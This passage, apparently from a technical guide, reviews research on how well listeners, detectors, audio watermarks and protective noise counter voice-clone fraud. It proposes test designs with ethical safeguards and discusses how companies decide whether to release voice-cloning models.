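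The results date from the end of 2024, and both voice generators and detectors have changed since then. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that neither this collection nor its predecessors contain speech from text-to-speech systems such as Dia2 and Maya1. It also notes that most detectors expect a complete recording, while a bank needs an answer during the call. A tester should record how many seconds of speech a detector needs before its score stabilizes.

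### What listeners can tell

In listening experiments, people judge either whether a voice sounds like the same person or whether it belongs to a real human being. The two judgments can differ, because a clone may sound perfectly human but not much like the daughter it is meant to imitate. For the fake lawyer in the Fideuram fraud, sounding human may have been enough.

In early experiments, listeners judged only whether a voice was real. Mai and colleagues found in 2023 that people were right about 70% of the time, but they used just one English and one Chinese speaker, and single sentences of 2 to 11 seconds. This summary comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), which reports a larger experiment on both questions. The researchers used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 paid volunteers from two short recordings each.

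In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked whether voice clones sound more human than real people do, as some studies have found for generated faces. They cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each. Their second experiment also included generic AI voices that did not imitate a particular person.

| Experiment | Listeners | Question | "Yes" for clones | "Yes" for genuine speech |
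|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington, identity | 304 | Same person as in a real recording? | 83% (median listener) | 100% (median listener) |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | Same person as in a real recording? | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington, authenticity | 300 | Is it real? | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan, clones and humans | 50 | Is it human? | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan, with generic AI voices added | 50 | Is it human? | 70% | 72% |

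#### The same person?

Much of the gap between the two identity experiments, 83% against 59%, comes from differences in their genuine recordings. Barrington's volunteers answered a series of prompts on their own equipment, so their genuine clips probably shared a microphone and a room. Tang and Groh used interviews and podcasts. In their experiment, 91% of responses were "same person" for two segments of a single recording, but only 69% were for two recordings made on different occasions. That 22-point drop is more than twice the gap between genuine recordings and clones.

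Clones also vary a lot in how convincing they are. In Tang and Groh's data, most listeners rejected the clone in 26% of the pairs, and listeners split evenly in another 16%. A tester who clones the voices of three colleagues could easily conclude that the product is harmless, or that it is perfect. Listeners could usually tell real people apart, even when their voices were similar. In Barrington's data, the median listener said "same person" for only 11% of such pairs.

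#### A real person?

The raw percentages mix up how well people can hear a difference with how readily they say "human". Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of genuine voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. For Lavan's listeners, 62% and 58% become 0.31 and 0.20, so d′ is about 0.1, which is almost no ability to tell them apart. Barrington's average figures give about 0.7. A listener with a d′ of 1 and no preference for either answer is right about 69% of the time.

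The preparation of the clips may explain why Lavan's clones did better. The researchers removed breaths, background noise and long pauses from both the clones and the human recordings, and regenerated any clone with an obvious fault. In Barrington's experiment, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, and they contained mouth clicks, "ums" and background noise. Removing such details from human speech makes it sound more like a machine. But a fraudster can also throw away bad clips, so Lavan's result is a fair estimate of what a careful attacker could achieve with a prepared message.

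In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played listeners 16 short call openings from actual scam scripts. People read half of them and generic AI voices read the other half, in calm and urgent versions. Most of the 22 listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

The average accuracy was 37.5%, worse than guessing. The researchers wrote hesitations such as "um" into the scripts, and people reading them aloud may have sounded less natural than people who really hesitate. The experiment also had only two human speakers and two AI voices. An accuracy of 37.5% implies a clearly negative d′, but Bhatti and colleagues report one near zero. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people can't reliably pick out AI voices in scam calls, but not that they do worse than chance.

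### From a listening test to an urgent call

In all these experiments, people listened to recordings with nothing at stake, and in most of them they knew what to listen for. A real victim is busy, perhaps frightened, and thinking about the request instead of the voice. Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse in that situation. A phone line also removes some of the detail that helps listeners recognize a clone.

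A real call also has some advantages for the listener, who hears more than a five-second clip and can ask questions. Barrington's listeners were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions.

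This advice may not work against voice conversion. Barrington's clones spoke from transcripts of spontaneous speech, which are hard to read naturally, but a fraudster who converts their own voice live supplies real hesitations and answers.

#### Do warnings and training help?

Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which audio quality and being told about possible fakes both affected how well people recognised fakes. A warning could help people hear the difference between real and fake speech, or just make them distrust everyone.

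Lavan's experiments show that hearing cloned voices can make people doubt real ones. Listeners called the same 40 human recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI, but only 62% of the time when the others were clones. Warning bank staff about clones could likewise make them doubt honest customers, so a test of such warnings has to include genuine calls.

Training people to listen for particular signs looks unpromising. Barrington's least accurate listeners relied on breathing more than the most accurate ones did, and background noise, a popular clue, didn't predict accuracy. Bhatti's listeners relied on pauses and filler words, which the AI voices also had. Barrington and colleagues played everyone two real and two AI examples before the authenticity test, but people still recognised only 61% of the clones. The study had no comparison group without examples, so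 the benefit of this brief training is unknown.

Suspicion alone may not protect people. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research on phone scams in which people went along with the caller despite voicing doubts. It is more useful to train people to hang up and call back on a known number, and to measure whether they do it.

### A small test

A company with a few weeks and a modest budget could start with 40 volunteers who agree to be cloned, varied in age, sex and accent. Each volunteer records five clips of unscripted speech on at least two days, and the company uses its product to generate five cloned clips of each person saying similar things. This gives 200 genuine clips and 200 cloned ones.

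The team then puts all 400 through each of these conditions:

| Condition | How to produce it |
|---|---|
| Clean file | Use the original recording or the product's output |
| Phone call | Call from a mobile to an ordinary line and record at the far end |
| Messaging app | Send the clip as a voice message and save what arrives |
| Noisy phone call | Repeat the phone call with recorded street or office noise in the room |
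| Loudspeaker | Play the clones from a laptop into a phone; have the volunteers repeat their lines live |
| Neural codec | Encode and decode every clip |

Local calls are enough, since distance made little difference in 2021. The team should set the detector's threshold beforehand on other recordings, then report false rejections, false acceptances and the minimum cost for each condition. If the errors rise but the minimum cost doesn't, a new threshold may fix the problem. With 200 clips of each kind, a measured error rate of 10% could mean a true rate of about 7% to 15%, and the actual range is wider still because the clips come from only 40 people. This is precise enough to find a serious failure but not to choose between two similar detectors.

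For the listening test, the team recruits two groups of 100 people and gives each person 40 trials, one per speaker, half clean and half from the phone call. One group hears pairs of recordings and decides whether both voices belong to the same person. The pairs should include two genuine recordings from different days, a genuine recording with a clone, and two people with similar voices. The other group hears single clips, half of them clones, and decides whether each is real. With one genuine clip and one clone per speaker, each version of a clip gets about 25 judgments. A fixed number of trials also prevents a few very active listeners from dominating the results. In Tang and Groh's study, the ten most active listeners supplied 30% of the judgments.

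A third exercise measures what people do. Another 200 volunteers each play an accounts clerk who receives two urgent payment requests by phone, one from a genuine "manager" and one from a clone, in random order. Half get a warning about voice clones first. The team counts how many approve each request and how many call back on the number in the company directory. With 100 people in each half, the test has about a four in five chance of detecting a drop in approvals of the cloned request from 50% to 30%. If the warning reduces approvals of the genuine request just as much, it has made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting clones.

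#### Protecting the people involved

Tang and Groh cloned celebrities' voices with the approval of an ethics committee, which is different from the consent of the celebrities. A company testing its own product can avoid this issue by using volunteers. The volunteers should know what the clones will say and who will hear them, and be able to withdraw. The team should keep the clones on a restricted system, use them only for the test, and delete them on an agreed date.

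An independent ethics reviewer should approve the exercise before anyone takes part. The team should tell the clerks beforehand that it is a simulation with invented money, and afterwards which caller was a clone. Nobody should enter real account details, and the team should call only people who have signed up.

The family scenario needs more care, because even a few seconds of a fake cry for help can cause real distress. The speaker and the relative should both agree in advance, and the relative should know that the clips contain acted distress. This warning makes the test less realistic and probably overstates how well people would spot clones in a real emergency. The team should accept that limitation, because a surprise call would put the relative through the same terror as the fraud.

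## Testing watermarks and protective noise

Detectors rely on traces that generators leave in the sound, and they do badly when a new generator leaves unfamiliar ones. When Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on speech from 18 open cloning models, the median equal error rate (EER) was 5% for XTTS and 41% for Qwen3-TTS. A watermark avoids this problem because the developer adds a signal that checking software is designed to find, so detection doesn't depend on how natural the speech sounds.

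A watermark has to survive whatever happens to the audio on its way to the listener, and the detection software must almost never find a watermark in speech that has none.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a watermark built from two neural networks trained together. The marking network takes a speech clip and produces a faint sound of the same length to add to it. The checking network looks for that sound. The audio has 16,000 samples (measurements of the sound wave) per second, and the checking network estimates how likely each one is to carry the mark.

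In each round of training, the marking network marks a one-second clip. The program then erases the mark from random stretches by replacing them with the original speech, silence or part of another recording. Next it edits the clip, for instance with a filter, noise, an echo or MP3 compression, most often choosing the edits that the checking network handles worst. The checking network then labels every sample as marked or unmarked. Training adjusts both networks to reduce labelling mistakes and make the mark harder to hear.

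To keep the mark inaudible, San Roman and colleagues rely on masking, the way a loud sound hides a quieter one at the same moment and a similar frequency. For each short window and frequency band, the program calculates:

audibility = loudness of the mark − loudness of the speech

Training concentrates on the windows and bands where this difference is largest, since a listener is most likely to hear the mark there. The mark can then be fairly strong wherever the speech covers it. AudioSeal's mark had about 17 times the energy of the one from WavMark, an older scheme. Speech marked by AudioSeal still scored slightly better on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality (4.47 against 4.30; the maximum is about 4.5). Human listeners gave AudioSeal 77 points out of 100, WavMark 72 and untouched speech 80. The margins of error were six or seven points, so the listeners may not have heard any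 difference.

Training with erased stretches teaches the checking network to locate the mark in time. When only one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the stretch AudioSeal flagged overlapped 99% with the true one, compared with 35% for WavMark. This would help locate a single replaced account number in an otherwise genuine recording.

AudioSeal can also embed a 16-bit message, which a company could use to record which version of its model made the clip. Reading the message is less reliable than detecting the watermark. In a test with 10,000 possible messages and a range of edits, AudioSeal identified the right version for 56% of the clips, and it matched 12% of the clips it flagged to the wrong version. A company should be careful about accusing a customer based on the message alone.

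### Chance matches

AudioSeal has a separate output for whether a clip is marked, but many schemes only decode a message and compare it with the expected one. Suppose a company puts the same 16-bit message in all its audio, and the check reports a mark only if every bit matches. An unmarked clip contains no message, so each decoded bit is in effect a coin toss. The chance that all 16 match is 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶), so a million unmarked clips will produce about 15 false alarms.

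Compression and noise usually flip a few bits, so a practical check has to tolerate some errors. If it allows up to two wrong bits out of 16, it accepts one pattern with no errors, 16 with one and 120 with two, which raises the chance of a false match to 137 in 65,536. The table gives the expected false alarms in a million unmarked clips.

| Wrong bits allowed | 16-bit message | 32-bit message |
|---|---|---|
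| 0 | 15 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 259 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 2,090 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10,635 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 105,057 | 57 |

A longer message therefore allows many more errors for the same number of false alarms, but more bits are harder to hide and recover.

The more wrong bits a watermark check has to tolerate, the more false alarms it raises. In *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) embedded a 32-bit message in speech and passed the speech through the neural codec EnCodec. At first 78.8% of the bits came out right, or about seven wrong bits per message. A check that tolerated seven would raise about 1,050 false alarms per million unmarked clips and still miss many marked ones. Training with EnCodec raised the share of correct bits to 97.1%, or about one wrong bit per message, which a check can tolerate with almost no false alarms.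 It also lowered the PESQ score, a measure of speech quality, from 3.73 to 3.43.

Two features of real systems add false alarms. If a company uses 1,000 different messages and accepts any of them, an unmarked clip has 1,000 chances to match, and a 16-bit exact match produces about 15,000 false alarms per million clips. The check may also have to try many starting points because the message's position in the clip is unknown. WavMark's check tries a new starting point every twentieth of a second, or 181 in a ten-second clip. With a 16-bit pattern, that could produce up to about 2,800 false alarms per million clips.

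The coin-toss assumption can also be wrong. San Roman and colleagues point out that developers trained most earlier decoders only on marked audio, so the training did not control what they output for unmarked audio. If a decoder tends to produce the same bits for all unmarked speech, a company that chooses a message similar to those bits will get far more false alarms than the table predicts.

So a tester has to run the check on a lot of real unmarked speech. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) calculates that showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,688 independent clips with no false alarms. The 3/*n* rule gives 3,000 because it uses a slightly less strict bound. That benchmark had only 46 unmarked audio clips, enough to rule out rates above about 8%.

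### What survives ordinary handling

*SoK*, a review of audio watermark robustness by Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), reports the broadest independent test. It covers nine schemes and 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, on speech and singing. An earlier benchmark, AudioMarkBench (2024), covered three schemes and 15 kinds of distortion, on speech alone.

None of the nine schemes survived every test. AudioSeal, Timbre and two others did best against noise, MP3 compression and resampling, recovering at least 70% of the message bits. Wen and colleagues count this as robust, but guessing would recover 50%. In a 16-bit message, 70% means about five wrong bits. The table above shows that a check that tolerates five wrong bits would flag more than a tenth of unmarked clips as watermarked.

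Playing marked audio through a loudspeaker and recording it again damaged the marks much more. At half a metre, only WavMark and Timbre still worked, and at 2.5 metres most schemes recovered fewer than 60% of the bits. Wen and colleagues tested only five clips per scheme this way, so the results are weak evidence about which scheme is best. But a fraudster who plays a clone from a laptop next to a phone may weaken the mark without intending to.

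More recent tests mostly come from papers that introduce a new scheme, whose developers have a reason to choose conditions that suit it. The older schemes' results are still useful. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tests several marks on speech from the generator CosyVoice 3, with these percentages of marked clips detected:

| Condition | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | CRAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
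| No edit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Faint noise (30 dB below the speech) | 100 | 61 | 86 | 100 |
| Light noise (20 dB below) | 98 | 4 | 39 | 100 |
| Clear noise (10 dB below) | 70 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Only frequencies below 3.5 kHz kept | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

WavMark failed when noise was added at 20 dB below the speech, which is a hundredth of the speech's energy and about what a quiet office might add. Cutting off the high frequencies, as a phone line does, did not harm any of the four watermarks. San Roman and colleagues, however, found WavMark useless after the same type of filter, presumably because theirs cut off more. A report that a watermark "survives low-pass filtering" is therefore incomplete without the cutoff frequency.

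#### False alarms after an edit

An edit can also make unmarked speech look marked. *KeyBound* (2026) sets each scheme's threshold on clean speech, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and then applies the same edits to marked and unmarked clips. After EnCodec, AudioSeal flagged 85% of the marked clips but also 58% of the unmarked ones. With the threshold reset so that few unmarked clips were flagged, it detected only 9% of the marked ones. KeyBound's own scheme has a similar fault in heavy noise, where it flagged about 80% of unmarked clips at its original threshold. Resetting the threshold fixed this completely.

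This is the same problem as with spoofing detectors whose thresholds don't carry over to new recordings, and it makes published survival rates hard to compare. San Roman and colleagues reported that AudioSeal detected 98% of marks after EnCodec, with 1% false alarms. They picked the best threshold separately for each edit, but this can't explain the gap between 98% and 9%, because the two false-alarm rates are similar. Different codec settings are a more likely explanation. In tests of another scheme, *CochlearMark* (2026) reports that survival fell from 87% to 20% as EnCodec's data rate dropped from 24,000 to 6,000 bits a second.

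#### Neural codecs

Neural codecs tend to damage watermarks because they rebuild the sound from only the information needed to reproduce the speech, and an inaudible watermark is by design not needed for that.

Developers have tried two remedies. The first puts the mark in the codec's internal description of the speech. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) did this with EnCodec in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, and the mark survived EnCodec fairly well even before they trained it to. The second includes codecs among the edits used in training. *CRAW* (2026) describes a version of Timbre with such training and an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so the decoder can correct errors.

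Training a watermark to survive one codec doesn't protect it against all of them, though. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) finds that watermarks trained to survive Mimi or SNAC also survived several older codecs, but that training on either one didn't protect against the other. Spoofing detectors trained on the output of one codec had a similar weakness. Testers should therefore include at least one codec that the watermark's developer didn't train on, preferably a recent one.

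#### Phone calls

Few of these tests use real phone calls. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) comes closer, with a mark meant for smartphone calls. The detector found 93% of marks in clean audio with 1% false alarms, and did nearly as well after MP3 compression, noise or resampling, but found only 80% after an echo was added. A filter that kept only a middle band of frequencies, as ordinary phone lines do, reduced the area under the curve (AUC) from 1.00 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. The mark survived the better internet-call codecs, but strong compression badly degraded it.

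Timing is another obstacle on a live call. *CallShield* (2026) argues that AudioSeal fits phone calls poorly because it works on one-second clips at 16,000 samples a second, while an ordinary line carries 8,000. Its own method marks 40-millisecond pieces at the lower rate. San Roman and colleagues describe AudioSeal as fast enough to check live audio, and its check ran up to 485 times faster than WavMark's, but that speed doesn't help if the phone line has already damaged the mark.

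#### Removal and forgery

Some people will deliberately try to remove a watermark. Wen and colleagues found a simple edit that left detection little better than guessing for all nine schemes, while the audio still scored well for quality. *ScrambleMark* (2026) reports evading three deployed commercial systems, including Google's SynthID and Resemble AI's watermark.

San Roman and colleagues found that attackers were much more successful when they knew more about the watermark detector, and recommend keeping its weights secret. But people can't run the detector on their own computers without the weights. Offering the detector through a public website is a compromise, since the company can limit how many files each person submits.

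Someone could also add a watermark to a genuine recording so that people dismiss it as AI. Watermarks can mislead ordinary detectors too. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) tested a commercial deepfake detector on 100 genuine clips with and without Resemble AI's PerTh watermark, and the share flagged as fake rose from about 4% to 13%. The vendor confirmed that this happened because much of the synthetic speech in its training data carried PerTh, so the detector had partly learned to find the watermark.

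If a company runs the tests in earlier sections on watermarked speech from its own product, the detector may have a low error rate only because it picks up the watermark, and may make more errors once a fraudster removes it. The company should also test the detector on copies of the same speech without the watermark.

### Marks in commercial products

SynthID is the most widely used of the watermarks here. According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, the software converts the sound into a spectrogram, adds the watermark to it and converts the result back into sound. Google says the watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

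| Company | Audio with a mark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google (SynthID) | Audio from Google's own AI tools | Anyone, through Google's website |
| OpenAI (SynthID) | Supported audio from ChatGPT and the API, since July 31, 2026 | Anyone, through OpenAI's website; developers, through an API |
| ElevenLabs (SynthID) | Speech by free users and some paid features since June 2026, with other products planned for July | Anyone with a free account |
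| Resemble AI (PerTh) | All speech from its Chatterbox model by default | Anyone who installs the open-source software |

Checking a suspicious clip can take several tools. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Google's public detector recognises audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. But ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says Google's tools can't yet read the SynthID marks in ElevenLabs audio. OpenAI's tool finds only OpenAI's marks, and its API accepts at most 60 seconds of audio.

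Even within one company's product, some audio has no watermark. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* says that nothing made before June 2026 has one, which includes the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, speech generated on its site with other companies' models generally isn't watermarked either. A red team should generate a clip in every way the product allows and check each clip for a watermark, as it did when testing consent.

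The makers' robustness claims are hard to use. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate without giving either number. He also says that nobody can copy the mark onto audio from elsewhere, a claim that an outside team should test. Resemble AI's *Resemble Watermarker* advertises 99.9% decoding accuracy, but a buyer also needs to know how the audio was edited before decoding and how often the software finds a mark in genuine speech.

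### How much a mark can do against fraud

Watermarks can't identify speech from a generator that doesn't add them, and criminals who run an open model on their own computer can delete any watermarking step it comes with. Someone also has to check for the watermark. The finance department at Fideuram had no reason to check, and a phone call leaves no file to upload unless somebody records it.

For these reasons, a missing mark is only weak evidence that audio wasn't AI-generated. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that a "not detected" result doesn't rule out even OpenAI's own models, because the mark may have degraded or the audio may come from an older model.

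A detected mark can still be strong evidence. The bank in the section on scoring had 100 clones among a million calls. Suppose 40 of those clones come from services that add marks, and 70% of the marks survive the phone line. If the check has one false alarm per million calls, the bank catches 28 clones and wrongly flags about one genuine caller. The spoofing detector with a 3.3% error rate caught 97 clones but flagged 33,000 genuine callers. The bank could act on a detected mark immediately and keep the spoofing detector for risky transfers.

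The advantage depends on the false-alarm rate. At 0.1%, the same check would flag 1,000 genuine callers while catching 28 clones. The benefit would also shrink as fraudsters learned which services add marks. The bank learns almost nothing when the check finds no mark, since 72 of the 100 clones are still among the unflagged calls.

Marks are probably more useful outside live fraud. A company can use them to check whether a harmful clip came from its own product. For the New Hampshire call, this would have been quicker than the outside analysis that traced it to ElevenLabs. A social media platform can check every upload automatically, at little cost. Also, many people who misuse a cloning service are not professional criminals. A teenager who clones a teacher's voice on a free account may not know about the mark or bother to remove it.

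### Signed records

A signed provenance record is attached to a file and states who made the file, when and with what tool. The maker signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check whether the record has been altered. The main standard is C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies.

A signed C2PA record can hold more information than a watermark, and forging one requires the maker's secret key. But uploading a file or changing its format can strip the record, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), which recommends using records and watermarks together. OpenAI's checking API looks for signed records only in images, so its audio check depends on the watermark. A phone call transmits only the sound, not the attached record, so C2PA can't help a bank clerk taking the call.

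A system can combine the two by having the watermark point to a signed record stored elsewhere. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) describes a check that decodes the mark, looks up the record and verifies its signature. On clean audio it decoded 694 of 695 marked pieces, and 1.5 million trials on unmarked speech produced no verified match. The speech came from a collection of only about five hours, so most of the trials must have reused the same recordings. A better reason to expect few false alarms is that a random string of bits is very unlikely to point to a valid signed record.

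### Protective noise

Watermarks label the output of a generator. Speakers can add protective noise to their own recordings before publishing them, to make cloning fail. The noise is supposed to be inaudible to people but disrupt the network that extracts the speaker's voice from a sample.

Jin and colleagues tested several methods of adding protective noise to speech in RVCBench, including SafeSpeech, its variant SPEC, and Enkidu. They added the noise to clean audiobook recordings, gave the protected recordings to 18 open cloning models, and measured how closely the clones resembled the speaker. SafeSpeech and SPEC worked best, reducing the resemblance for most of the models by varying amounts.

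Jin and colleagues then tried to undo SPEC with an ordinary noise-removal program before cloning. The clones improved a little for some models but in most cases stayed clearly worse than clones from unprotected speech. This is encouraging, because someone with no special skills might try the same thing. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, since the researchers tried only one program, which wasn't designed to remove this kind of noise. They also gave the protected files directly to the models, so the results don't show whether the noise would still work after a social media site compressed the recording.

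Protective noise can make a clone worse without making it useless. The tests used software to compare voices, and a frightened parent on a bad phone line might accept a clone that the software scores poorly. A company that sells protective noise should repeat the listening test from the previous section with clones made from protected and unprotected recordings.

Protective noise is of little use to people whose voices are already public, such as executives. They can't add noise to copies that others have saved, or to recordings made by journalists and conference organisers. It could help people with few recordings online, such as the daughter in Martinez, if an app added it automatically to everything they posted, but one unprotected video from a friend would still be enough for an attacker to clone their voice.

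Speakers could instead put a watermark in their recordings and hope that clones inherit it. When Wen and colleagues retrained generators on recordings marked with Timbre, the generated speech carried the mark with nearly all its bits intact. But none of the marks they tested carried over into zero-shot clones, which are now the usual kind.

### What a watermark test should report

The tester should begin with false alarms, because a watermark is useful only if people can trust a positive result. Showing a false alarm rate below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 unmarked genuine recordings from many speakers, in the languages and styles the detector will be used on. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million recordings, or a long watermark message and evidence that the decoder's output on unmarked speech is random.

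The tester sets the threshold on these clean recordings and does not change it afterward. The tester then runs both marked and unmarked clips through each condition of the small test in the last section. For each condition, the report gives the share of marks detected, the share of unmarked clips flagged, and the strength of the noise or compression. Playing 3,000 ten-second clips over a phone line takes a little over eight hours, so the company can measure false alarms on real calls as well as on clean files. The company should also report results by clip length, since a scam message may last only a few seconds.

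If the mark carries a message, the report should state the message's length in bits, how many errors the check tolerates and how often the wrong source is identified. To judge audio quality, listeners can compare marked and unmarked versions of the same clip without knowing which is which. An automatic score such as PESQ also helps, but it may miss a faint hiss in the pauses, where no speech masks it.

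Finally, testers must report who can run the check, on what kind of file, and how long it takes. A watermark that a bank can't check during a call won't stop a fraudulent transfer, though it may still help investigators later.

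## Deciding on release and watching for misuse

A safeguard's test results should count towards a release decision only if the safeguard will still apply after the release. If a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), people who download them can skip the company's consent checks, logs and account bans, however well those worked in testing.

### The release options

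| Option | What outsiders can do | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Read the paper and listen to samples | Everything except the published method |
| Preset voices only | Generate speech in voices the provider chose | The voices, filters, logs, watermark and accounts |
| Cloning for verified customers | Clone voices under a contract | All of these, plus who gets access and what proof of consent they need |
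| General cloning | Clone a voice after signing up | Consent checks, blocked voices, filters, logs, watermark and accounts |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and modify the model | The licence terms, and whatever the provider left out of the download |

A provider can reverse any of the first four by changing its own service. It can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

#### Withheld models

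Meta withheld its Voicebox model and code in June 2023 because of the risk of misuse. Voicebox could match a voice from two seconds of audio. Meta instead published samples and a research paper, including details of a classifier for recognising Voicebox speech (*Introducing Voicebox*, 2023). Microsoft made a similar choice with VALL-E 2. Its *VALL-E Family* page calls the model purely a research project and says that real-world use should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a model for detecting the synthetic speech.

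Withholding a model mostly delays public access to similar capabilities. Voicebox was withheld, but F5-TTS, an open model that also uses flow matching, appeared the following year. By January 2026 anyone could download Qwen3-TTS. The delay may still have prevented some fraud, but nobody can measure how much.

#### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine, first developed in late 2022, clones a voice from a 15-second sample. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company used it to power ChatGPT's voices from September 2023 and six preset voices for developers from that November, with samples recorded by professional actors. The public therefore used the model for months without access to its cloning feature.

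OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) revealed that a small group of partners had been testing custom voices. Partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and couldn't let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It also named two conditions for any broad release: a check that the speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

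More than two years later, OpenAI still limits cloning from a recording to eligible customers, and each organisation can make at most 20 such voices. OpenAI requires a consent recording, which meets the first of the 2024 conditions, but its developer guide doesn't mention a no-go list. For voices made from a written description, the limit is 100 per organisation, and customers may not request a named person's voice.

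Other companies limit access by location. xAI offers custom voices only in the United States, except in Illinois. Its documentation gives no reason, but Illinois has a strict biometric privacy law that covers voiceprints.

#### VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers, on August 25, 2025. Eleven days later, it announced that it had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code (*VibeVoice*, 2025). It didn't describe the misuse. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft said it would keep the page disabled until it was confident that such use was no longer possible.

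By then it was too late to withdraw the model. According to the update log of a community copy, *VibeVoice* (2025), the backup was made on September 4, the day before Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft also hasn't fully withdrawn the model. In 2026, its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still listed the weights of the 1.5B version, with about 35,000 downloads.

Microsoft released its next voice model that December with fixed voices, supplied in a form that users can't easily replace, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to get in touch. The same collection lists about 649,000 downloads for that model. The comparison with the older model is rough, because download counts include automated downloads and the older model had lost its official code, but it suggests that many developers can manage without voice cloning.

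#### Open weights in 2026

Mistral AI, a French company, also separated speech generation from cloning. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The public version, Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, comes with 20 preset voices, and its download page refers anyone who wants a custom voice to the company's own platform. Mistral left out the encoder, which turns a voice sample into something the model can use. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, trying to clone a voice with the public version produces an error.

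This is a much stronger restriction than a licence term, though a determined group might be able to build a replacement. Before the release, a red team should find out how hard that would be, since the provider can't do anything about it later.

Other developers, including the Qwen team, released their voice cloning capabilities. Zyphra published the weights of ZONOS2, which it promotes for the fidelity of its clones. The disclaimer in *OmniVoice* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) prohibits unauthorised cloning, impersonation and fraud. This gives the developers grounds to complain about misuse but doesn't prevent it.

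Genpio manually reviews each request for its multilingual cloning model and rejects applicants who can't be identified or don't state a use. It can also revoke approval. The review should deter casual misuse and leave a record of who received the model, but revoking approval doesn't delete a user's copy, and an approved user could leak the model.

### The argument over open release

Developers who publish weights mostly give research as their reason. The Qwen team says it released its model to help community research and development, and Mistral says something similar. Outside testers have used Qwen3-TTS in ways its developers hadn't. *Beyond the Benchmark* compares it with three other open models on read speech, emotional speech, meetings and air-traffic control, using eighteen objective measures, a spoofing detector and a listening test. The type of speech explained four times as much of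 the variation in results as the choice of model. A company that tests its model only on read speech could easily miss how much the results depend on the type of speech.

Accessibility is the most sympathetic argument for voice cloning. In OpenAI's preview, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Another partner gave non-verbal people voices they could keep across languages. But these projects ran under restricted access, so they are better evidence for careful cloning than for open weights. With open weights, though, a patient can run the model at home and keep their voice even if a company changes its prices or closes.

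The third argument for release, that detector builders need samples, is weaker than it looks because a provider can give them thousands of clips without releasing the model.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have all argued for restricting at least some cloning models. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), on a new cloning model, takes a middle position. It recommends that anyone releasing a model document where the training data came from and whether speakers consented, define acceptable uses, and consider watermarks and a tested detector.

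Much of the disagreement is about what one more model adds. If fraudsters can already download Qwen3-TTS, another model of the same quality gives them little, unless it works in a language the others handle badly, runs on a cheap phone, or is harder to detect. A company can measure these differences by running the same tests on its own model and the best open ones, using speech without a watermark.

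### Tracing a clip to its source

After release, a provider needs to be able to tell whether a suspicious clip came from its product, and from which account.

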